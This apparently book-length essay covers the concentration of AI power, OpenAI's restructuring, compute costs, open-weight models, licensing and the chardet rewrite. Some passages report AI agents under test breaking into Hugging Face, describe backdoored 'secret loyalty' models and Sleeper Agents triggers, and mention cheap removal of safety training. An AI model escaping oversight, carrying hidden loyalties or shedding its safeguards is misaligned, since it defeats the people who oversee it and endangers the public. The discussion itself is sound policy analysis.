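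Some governments let communities make their own rules and also give them a legal authority to turn to when a neighbouring community breaks an agreement. Irrigation communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in local courts more than a century ago. In Switzerland, Haller and other researchers found that village corporations, working within the law of their canton, have managed pastures and forests for several centuries.

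## How the capacity to build advanced AI became concentrated, 2015 to 2026

Villagers can govern a pasture because they already have one, and the volunteers who wrote Linux and Wikipedia mostly owned the computers they needed. But no group of volunteers could afford the machines it takes to build an advanced AI model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good case because its founders set out to share what they made.

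### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then the head of an investment programme for start-ups. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Musk gave a political reason for this. He thought the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group could have far more power than everyone else (quoted in The Kurzweil Library, *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*).

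The founders were less committed to openness in private. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought everyone would still benefit from the results. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 after Musk sued it, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI obviously chose emails that helped its case, but they still show that the public promise was weaker than it sounded.

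The founders also worried about each other. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes an email in which Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman objected to a structure that would let Musk become a "dictator". Musk told them to leave or carry on as a non-profit.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it, citing both competition and safety. Both reasons favoured secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. OpenAI later published the weights of two less capable models, in August 2025.

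OpenAI also changed because it needed more money. Its donors had pledged $1 billion in 2015, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By 2019 they needed far more, so they created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in the subsidiary and had put in over $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. Microsoft's profits were capped at 100 times its initial investment, and it had no seat on the non-profit's board. In late 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion on the condition that it would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company without profit caps.

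### The attorneys general and the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed having a new company run the business while the non-profit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. But the non-profit controlled the subsidiary that ran the business, and American law requires a charity to use what it owns for its stated purpose. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce this, so a state's attorney general does it for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI, whom the state's attorney general represents, as "all of humanity".

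Campaigners therefore appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based. A coalition of California charities argued that the public was owed the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets. The Not For Private Gain campaign, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, argued that the non-profit should keep control. In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control.

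The restructuring went through that October on conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) and his Delaware counterpart had negotiated. The non-profit appoints the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a model's release. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and the non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

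Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the restructuring much better than OpenAI's first plan but worse than the structure it replaced. The non-profit received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, but lost its right to all profits above the old caps and its right to govern any AGI OpenAI built. It would also receive more shares if the share price rose tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed. The same people sat on the boards of the non-profit and the company, except for Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, so the non-profit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

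Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. He did not give details, so it is hard to know how much the company gave up.

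The committee faced its hardest test in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and took a week to realise that they were responsible. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee had known about earlier escapes, or that it had any staff of its own. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had also not named the second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board, although it had until late October to do so. The campaign is critical of OpenAI, but much of its complaint is that the public cannot check such things, which is true whether or not one shares its criticisms.

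Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. The attorneys general can still enforce the conditions on safety decisions. The campaign won those conditions through officials who could block what the other side wanted, which is also how the Cambridge review board got its influence. Few citizens will ever have that kind of leverage over an AI company, because most AI companies were never charities.

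### Why a skilled volunteer cannot build the real thing

Linus Torvalds could write and test the first Linux kernel on his own PC, but training an advanced AI model takes far more computing power than a PC has. Musk's company xAI released one such model, Grok 4, in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers do. A top gaming card might manage 10¹⁴ of these a second in practice, so training Grok 4 on one card would take about 160,000 years, even if the model could fit in its memory.

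Grok 4 is a rather old example, but there is no comparable public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Their developers do not publish enough about how they trained these models, so any exact figure is a guess.

Very few companies can make the chips needed for advanced AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes several steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. Nvidia designs the AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their circuits. Even a well-funded new laboratory has to wait for chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

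AI chips also need data centres with large power supplies. In September 2026, Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the average power use of 800,000 American homes. Electricity accounted for only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing the four models that Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch studied in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), but a power connection large enough for such a data centre is difficult to get.

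Spending on this scale favours companies that were already rich. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. That total, not all of which is for AI, comes to nearly $2 billion a day, nearly twice the total OpenAI's donors pledged in 2015. Laboratories without their own data centres depend on companies that have them. As part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported.

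Staff are also expensive, accounting for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs in Cottier's study. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Free software projects also depended on a few very able people, but they could do their best work at home, whereas an AI researcher who leaves a big laboratory loses the computers she could use to test her ideas.

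Data is probably the least concentrated of these inputs. Epoch estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of public text written by people, and much of it is on websites that anyone can visit. The richest companies still have an advantage because they can afford legal costs and can pay experts to write training examples. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which no volunteer project could have afforded.

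Revenue pays for the next round of AI development. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. Even the lower figure is ten million times the $2,000 a year that OpenSSL received in donations before Heartbleed. Companies with many users also get more feedback, which helps them improve their models.

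The United Nations panel counts 107 notable models from 2025, of which American institutions produced 59 and Chinese ones 35. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the total. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Both counts have gaps, since "notable" is a judgement and some clusters are secret, but the gaps would have to be very large to change the overall pattern.

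### Training, running and using

Training, running and using a frontier model take very different resources, so people who disagree about whether AI is concentrated are often talking about different activities.

| | What it takes | Who could do it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Tens of thousands of chips or more, specialist staff, and at least hundreds of millions of dollars | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese |
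| Run | A copy of the weights and enough memory to hold them | For closed models, the owner and its cloud partners; for the largest open ones, anyone with a server costing several hundred thousand dollars, or the money to rent one |
| Use | An internet connection and the permission of whoever runs the model | More than a billion people a week, for conversational AI in general |

Use is by far the most widespread of the three and the easiest to take away. In early June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not easily tell who was American, so it took both models offline for everybody, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. One start-up founder who had built his work around Fable compared losing it to losing a drug. He had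 paid for access but had no say in the decision.

The panel similarly says that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may have plenty of AI but little practical control over its safeguards or how well it works in local languages. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the experts to assess the most capable models, so they would also struggle to bargain over them.

### Evidence that capability is spreading

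Despite all this spending, the leading developers' models are not far ahead of those that anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on its index, which combines scores from many tests. On that measure, a hospital or university with a good server could run and control a model about as capable as the best available the previous winter.

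Epoch reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was also falling quickly, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. Training can also be cheaper than the totals above suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million in chip rental. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the large stock of chips its parent company had already bought, so starting from nothing would cost more. Still, V3 showed that a fairly small company could come close to the leaders.

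Some users have started to move away from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, the three companies' combined share fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026, and DeepSeek took the lead. Users switched partly because of price and partly because they feared losing access. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and its figures leave out the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT directly.

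This is good evidence that running and using capable models is getting easier, but much weaker evidence that training them is. The companies behind the best open models are large or well funded, most are Chinese, and any of them can stop publishing new weights. Meta championed open models for years but has since stepped back from them.

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag is based only on released models, and a company may use a better one internally for months before anybody else sees it. A four-month lag matters little to a school that wants help with marking, but it could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up AI research, because the leader could then gain more in four months than it used to gain in a year. The panel notes that access to frontier models is already becoming important for producing the next generation of them.

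### From concentration to political power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain why they think concentrated control of AI could lead to a coup. A few companies also dominate the market for large passenger jets, but that does not raise the same concern.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and all these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

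An officer may refuse an order because of conscience, family or some idea of the law, but whoever trains an AI system may be able to make it loyal to one person. A head of state could demand this openly, in the name of discipline. Someone inside a laboratory could also do it in secret, by training a model to behave normally until the person it secretly served needed it. If that model then helped to build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on.

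Their third concern is exclusive access. One laboratory's systems might become much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, while only a few people there could use the full version. Those people, or a government that took over the project, would then have abilities no opponent could match. Davidson and his colleagues conclude that a small group, perhaps even one person, could seize power this way. They worry about heads of state and military officers as well as company leaders. They want developers to check models for secret loyalties and to share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, a remedy that overlaps with the case for openness.

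The power to refuse may be more fragile than it looks, because it depends on someone needing what the refusers provide. Zimmermann's users could ignore the government's encryption, and the Moscow soldiers could stay where they were, but neither refusal would have mattered if the government had not needed them.

Some of the premises have better support than others. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour is possible. A model they trained to write unsafe code only when its prompt gave a certain year kept doing so after standard safety training. The claim that AI can replace soldiers is still a forecast. The assumption that AI will reliably obey looks weakest at present. A plotter needs systems that do what he wants, and OpenAI could not keep its own agents from attacking another company. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel, said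 at its launch that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This unreliability gives some protection against a coup, but it is an undesirable safeguard, and companies are working hard to remove it.

In July 2026, the United Nations panel of 40 scientists appointed to assess AI for member states also warned that leaving AI to so few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and make those in power less answerable to voters. The panel included only findings with broad support among its members, so its warning carries more weight than one research group's scenario, but it is also vaguer. The panel documents the concentration in detail but offers little evidence on the political consequences, though it mentions mass data collection and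 companies' influence over their regulators.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone intending it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, one that can arise even when every AI system works as its makers meant. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the law is poorly suited to detecting this. Rules such as the European Union's AI Act mostly deal with how people use a system and apply after its developer has made the main design choices. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that a few companies do know a good deal at the early stage, while the public does not.

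The UN itself may be adding to the concentration its panel warns about. McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's push for countries to adopt AI quickly could entrench the same few companies, since most countries would be adopting their products. Common Dreams noted that, on the day the panel reported, news also broke of a new UN-convened AI commission whose members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and the president of Microsoft.

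### The case that power will disperse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this account. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability gives nobody much power until organisations put it to use, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, about forty years after the first power stations. During the delay, rivals can copy the technology and legislators can catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that keeping AI in a few hands for safety would create the concentration of power that people fear.

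The UN panel's own account of adoption partly supports this. It finds that access alone creates no economic value, because firms also need suitable data, trained staff and new ways of working, all of which cost money. OpenAI had a clear lead when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but within a few years several competitors had models about as good.

Slow adoption is a convincing reason to doubt that one AI company will soon control the economy. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could enable a coup, which would require only a few institutions, such as an army or a security service, to adopt it. A determined leader can order them to do so much faster than hospitals or car makers would on their own.

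Competition is a better safeguard, as long as no competitor gets far ahead and no government controls them all. Its limits showed in June 2026, when the US government restricted the best models of both Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, even though the companies were fierce rivals. Customers could still turn to Chinese open models, which the US government could not switch off. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that this option might disappear too, because China would probably not want models as powerful as Mythos to be open either.

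## What open-weight models let citizens do, 2022 to 2026

Like free software, an open-weight model can't be taken away from people who have downloaded it. But the four freedoms of free software (to run a program, to study and change it, to share it, and to share changed versions) are defined for programs that have source code. An AI model has no exact equivalent, so its users get some of these freedoms almost in full and others hardly at all.

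### Running a model

The main obstacle to running a model is memory, because the computer has to hold all its weights. Developers often publish each weight as two bytes of data. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, which take up about 16, 140 and 810 gigabytes. Users can round each weight to half a byte, which cuts those figures to about 4, 35 and 200 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. The smallest model then fits on an ordinary laptop, while the largest still needs an expensive server.

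Stallman advised people who use an online translator to run a free program on their own computer instead. For language tasks, such programs were once a poor substitute, but a small open-weight model can now translate a letter well without the text leaving the user's computer. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites a study in which the open-weight model Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases. A hospital could run it without sending patients' records to another company.

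### Studying the weights

A programmer can find the line in a tax program's source code that sets the rate, but a language model's habit of overusing the word "delve" comes from a very large number of weights that mean nothing on their own. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) mentions one guess, that the habit came from Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can't check this without the data.

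Even a model's developer can't read its weights. Unlike an executable, a model has no readable version to publish. The nearest equivalent is the data and code that produced the weights.

Researchers can still inspect a model much better with its weights than through a chat window. They can ask the same question ten thousand times, knowing that the company has not altered the model in between. They can also measure activity inside the model and switch parts of it off to see what changes. Some faults, though, are much easier to find in the training data. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse in a dataset behind popular image generators, which he could search only because it was public.

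### Changing a model

Fine-tuning needs little computing power because it can leave most of the model unchanged. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. A common method called low-rank adaptation freezes this grid and trains two smaller ones, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Multiplying these together gives a full-sized grid of adjustments, which the user adds to the original. The user trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the number in the original grid. The method works better for changing a model's style or speciality than for teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

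Outsiders have used fine-tuning to overrule a developer's choices. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of DeepSeek's R1 found it would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had trained to answer such questions. Fine-tuning also lets people remove safety training, for less than $200 according to Nobel and colleagues.

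Rebuilding a model is much harder. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 took about 31 million hours of chip time. At a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, that would cost about $60 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Meta has also never released the training data. Nobel and colleagues conclude that nobody can truly fork such a model. They compare it to a cake, which doesn't reveal its exact ingredients or how it was baked. Users also can't send the developer a correction, as programmers can with Linux, because neither side can tell what a change to the weights will do by reading it. When the developer releases a new version, users have to redo their fine-tuning.

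Outsiders can sometimes improve an open-weight model beyond what its developer achieved. In January 2025 DeepSeek made a Llama model much better at mathematics than Meta had, by fine-tuning it on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model. But DeepSeek needed a stronger model of its own to do this, and very few of Llama's users had one.

### Licences and forbidden uses

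A model's licence determines whether people may pass it on. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, is stricter. Nobel and colleagues compared it with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software. People may copy the model and share changed versions, as the definition requires, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and everyone has to respect a list of forbidden uses. Meta also refused to license the versions that handle images to anyone based in the European Union. Meta could remove these restrictions by rewording the licence, but it would have to publish the training data to let people change the model as thoroughly as it can.

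Some developers restrict uses on ethical grounds. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid a list of harmful applications, such as surveillance and crime prediction, and anyone who passes on the model must also pass on the list, just as copyleft requires people to pass on freedoms. BigScience, an international group of researchers, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) counts Llama, Gemma and many DeepSeek models among those with use restrictions. It also calls for more research into whether such licences work.

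Developers may struggle to enforce these licences. They can't see what people do with private copies, which was also a problem for Hacktivismo's licence. The legal basis is uncertain too, because courts haven't settled whether anyone owns copyright in model weights, which are numbers produced by training. Without copyright, a developer might have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who accepted the terms. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell found one RAIL licence so unclear that he wondered whether its drafters meant to take action against unethical uses or mainly to express concern about them (Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*).

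In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called these licences "nonfree and unethical", according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Its main complaint was that they don't require what users need to control a model, such as the training data and the source code. The foundation wanted people to fight injustice by other means, including public support for free software. Those means would not stop a police force from using a model for surveillance, and a RAIL licence would stop it only if somebody found out and sued.

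A few projects release nearly everything used to build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data, code and weights of its OLMo models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025 with its weights, training code and scripts for assembling its data from public sources.

| Release | Examples | Run | Study | Change | Share |
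|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, permissive licence | DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss | For any purpose | Weights and behaviour, but not the data | Fine-tune | Freely |
| Weights, restricted uses | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | Except for forbidden uses | Weights and behaviour, but not the data | Fine-tune | With the restrictions attached |
| Weights, data and code | OLMo, Apertus | For any purpose | The training data as well | Fine-tune, or rebuild with enough computing power | Freely |

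Because OLMo's training data is open, its developers can offer a tool that finds passages in the data with the same wording as the model's answer. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start. Someone puzzled by a closed model's use of "delve" has no such starting point. Smith and colleagues observe that projects like OLMo get less attention and use than the large companies' models.

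### The Open Source AI Definition

If a model has no source code, it is unclear what an "open source" model should include. Free software requires sharing a program in the form that developers prefer for changing it. For a model, that form is the weights if the change is small, and the data and training code if the change is large.

The Open Source Initiative spent two years working out what counts as open source AI and published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let everyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. The developer need not publish the training data, but must give enough detail about it for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That means describing all the data, including any the developer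 can't share, explaining how it was selected and filtered, and saying where people can get the parts that are public or for sale.

The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives legal reasons for not requiring developers to release their training data. Copyright and privacy law differ from country to country, so a developer who can lawfully train on a text may not be allowed to distribute it. According to the group's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requiring release would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed models could train on everything.

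Advocates of free software objected that users need the data itself. In slides from early 2025, the Free Software Foundation said that training data should be free and that people should be able to adjust a model and retrain it from scratch. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* explains that the group avoided any process that would endorse what companies already do, because those companies hope to pass off their products as "FOSS enough" (FOSS is free and open-source software). A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's own forum wrote in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* that collecting and choosing the data seems to be most of the work on many models, so outsiders who lack the data can't take part in it. A 2025 proposal to Debian's developers would have rejected some models that the definition might accept.

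The Open Source Initiative asked what developers can lawfully publish, while its critics asked what users need. The Initiative's argument is strong for medical records, which nobody should put online, but weaker for web pages that anyone can already visit. The test of equivalence is also hard to apply, because the only way to be sure is to train another model, which somebody without similar data could not do. OLMo and Apertus show that developers can build useful models from data they can disclose, though these models are less capable than the best open-weight ones.

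The definition has been more successful at ruling out systems that are not open source AI, and Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) describes this as its main value. When the Open Source Initiative tested its criteria on existing models, OLMo passed, Llama 2 failed, and BLOOM would probably have passed under a different licence. By mid-2026, Smith and colleagues still found no single agreed definition, and the disagreement over data was unresolved.

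### Who gains from openness

Meta nevertheless called Llama "open source" for years. Critics call this open-washing, which means marketing a system as open while withholding parts that people need in order to examine or reuse it. The label can bring legal advantages as well as goodwill. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers have fewer duties if they publish a model's weights, its architecture and information about its use. Nobel and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't demand the datasets in return.

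David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness of this kind can strengthen the largest firms. Outsiders who build on a company's model find its faults and write tools for it without pay. They still need chips and cloud services, which the same few companies sell or control. Smith and colleagues, who include Widder, give the example of PyTorch, software from Meta that many researchers use to build models. They argue that whoever controls such a tool can influence how everyone else works.

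Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, accepts much of this criticism but argues that even partly open models can cut costs and help smaller firms learn, and that fierce competition between the leading companies gives them a continuing reason to release such models. The success of Chinese open models supports Foster's view of who can use and adapt AI, though Widder and his colleagues seem right about who decides what to build next.

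Nobel and colleagues propose to stop calling whole AI systems open or closed. They divide AI into seven components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational controls and records, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, with different benefits and dangers. For example, a company could publish its system prompts and records of how its model performs but keep the weights private. That would help people inspect the model without making its safeguards easy to remove. Nobel and colleagues criticise American policy documents that treat openness as only a matter of publishing the weights.

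Seven separate grades are more useful to a legislator than a single label, because each of a citizen's powers over AI depends on different components. They may be less useful to the public, because they are hard to campaign about and a company could advertise whichever component was cheapest to open.

### What Llama's users kept

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that open source AI was "the path forward". A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Axios reported in April 2026 that Meta had replaced Llama 4 with a closed model, Muse Spark. That August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times.

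A clinic that had built a service on Llama could keep using its copy after Meta launched Muse Spark, and the copy worked as well as before. The clinic could also keep fine-tuning the model and sharing the results. Under the licence, Meta can withdraw permission only from users who break the terms.

Llama's users could copy the weights as easily as the Redis contributors had copied their code, but this did not enable them to produce the next Llama. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and bringing it fully up to date requires training on a scale that few of them could afford, with data that Meta had not released. Their realistic choice was to move to another company's open model and redo their fine-tuning. Muse Glimmer gave them another open model to choose from, but Meta had again decided which model to publish and when.

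### The chardet dispute

AI is also changing what free software licences can protect. Chardet is a component that many Python programs use to work out how a text file represents its characters. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the Lesser GPL, a weaker form of copyleft that lets closed programs use a component but requires changed versions of it to stay free. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted Python to include it as standard, but the licence was an obstacle.

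On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite", 41 times as fast as the previous version. Anthropic's Claude had written it in five days under his direction. Pilgrim, who had left the public internet in 2011, reappeared on 4 March to object. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), he argued that Blanchard knew the old code too well to write an independent replacement, and that "a fancy code generator" gave Blanchard no extra rights.

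Copyright protects the way a programmer writes a program, but anyone may write a different program that does the same job. Companies that want to prove their version is independent use a "clean room", in which one team studies the old program and describes what it does, and a second team writes the new one without seeing the old code. Blanchard admits he only approximated this. He knew the old code, and Claude's training data included it. He first said he had started with no access to the old source. His later account, based on the full transcripts, shows that Claude read several old files, some at his request. It read the longest, at 567 lines, without being asked, after the main part of the program was finished.

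In his defence, Blanchard ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector, which found at most 1.3 per cent similarity between versions 6 and 7. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the Lesser GPL, saw no basis for requiring that licence, because nobody had identified protected material from the old code in the new version (Willison (2026)). Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks he is probably right. *You never actually own a project* sides with Pilgrim. Corbet points out that a translation into another programming language would also score very low, yet most people would call it a derived work. When Blanchard published his account, no court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

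In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the code of six copyleft projects. The agents then repaired each rewrite using a fixed set of tests, and no person edited the code. For 54 of the rewrites, the instructions asked for a complete redesign. Of these, 42 scored below 25 per cent on JPlag, which measures similarity between programs, and 34 of the 42 also passed the tests. In a separate group of 15 rewrites, the first draft took a median of 18 minutes. An agent given the original code can therefore often produce a version that looks unrelated to it.

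The scores were also erratic. The researchers ran each of the 18 combinations of agent and project three times, and in 7 of them the scores fell on both sides of 25 per cent. The rewrites kept about half of the original's distinctive details, but programs that the researchers had written independently for the same tasks often contained as many. The tests exercised only 20 to 58 per cent of the original code, so some rewrites may have had undetected faults. Blanchard's 1.3 per cent is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though none of this shows that he copied anything, especially as he started from an empty folder.

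### What rewriting does to copyleft

Copyleft has worked partly because avoiding it was expensive. A company that wanted a closed version of a GPL program could obey the licence or pay programmers to write a replacement, and obeying was usually cheaper. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that AI has removed this incentive to comply. Meeker is less alarmed, because the owner of a rewrite has to maintain it and persuade people to trust it, which usually costs more than complying. Blanchard didn't have to win that trust, since he already controlled a package name with 130 million downloads a month. Maintenance may also become less of an obstacle if AI makes it cheaper.

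Chardet's users have lost very little so far. Version 7 is free software, and version 6 is still available under its old licence. A volunteer who packages chardet for Fedora (2026), a version of Linux, said he could stay with version 6 for quite a while. But users have lost the assurance that future versions will stay free, because a company can now improve chardet and sell the result as a closed product.

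Copyleft has a further problem if nobody owns the copyright in AI-written code. Blanchard avoided the question by switching again, to a licence that imposes no conditions on users. A copyleft project can't do that, because its conditions depend on copyright. The Free Software Foundation was still working out its position on AI-written code in October 2025, according to Corbet's *The FSF considers large language models* (2025). The foundation has also tried to extend copyleft to the models. In March 2026 it urged Anthropic to release its models and their training code to users under a free licence, because the training data included a book the foundation had published under copyleft terms (TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026)).

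Cheap rewriting also threatens closed software. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) describes people using AI to work out how a program behaves and build a replacement, even without its source code. Stallman's group did the same by hand when it wrote GNU to replace the commercial system Unix. Today, someone in his position whose printer's maker refuses to share the code might get an AI agent to write a new driver. But the law gives the owners of closed programs protections that it doesn't give copyleft projects. A replacement can infringe copyright by imitating a program's screens, as a recent imitation of Photoshop may have done. American law also restricts breaking the digital locks that companies put on their software, so a user whose AI agent breaks one could be sued.

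## The dispute over releasing powerful models to everyone, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, developers, governments and researchers have argued about when the danger of publishing a model's weights outweighs the benefit. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so nobody can cut off a clinic that depends on Llama or a fraudster who downloaded the same files.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. It published a small version, with about 124 million weights, but withheld the full one, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released two larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. In November OpenAI published the full model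 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and complained that academics couldn't check its claims without the model. The delay could work only until somebody else built the same thing. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

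It is hard to say whether the caution over GPT-2 was worthwhile. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous.

### The debate of 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody leaked them on 4chan. Meta published Llama 2 openly that July.

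Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of publishing in other ways, such as giving auditors special access. A month later Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a public statement that openness makes AI safer.

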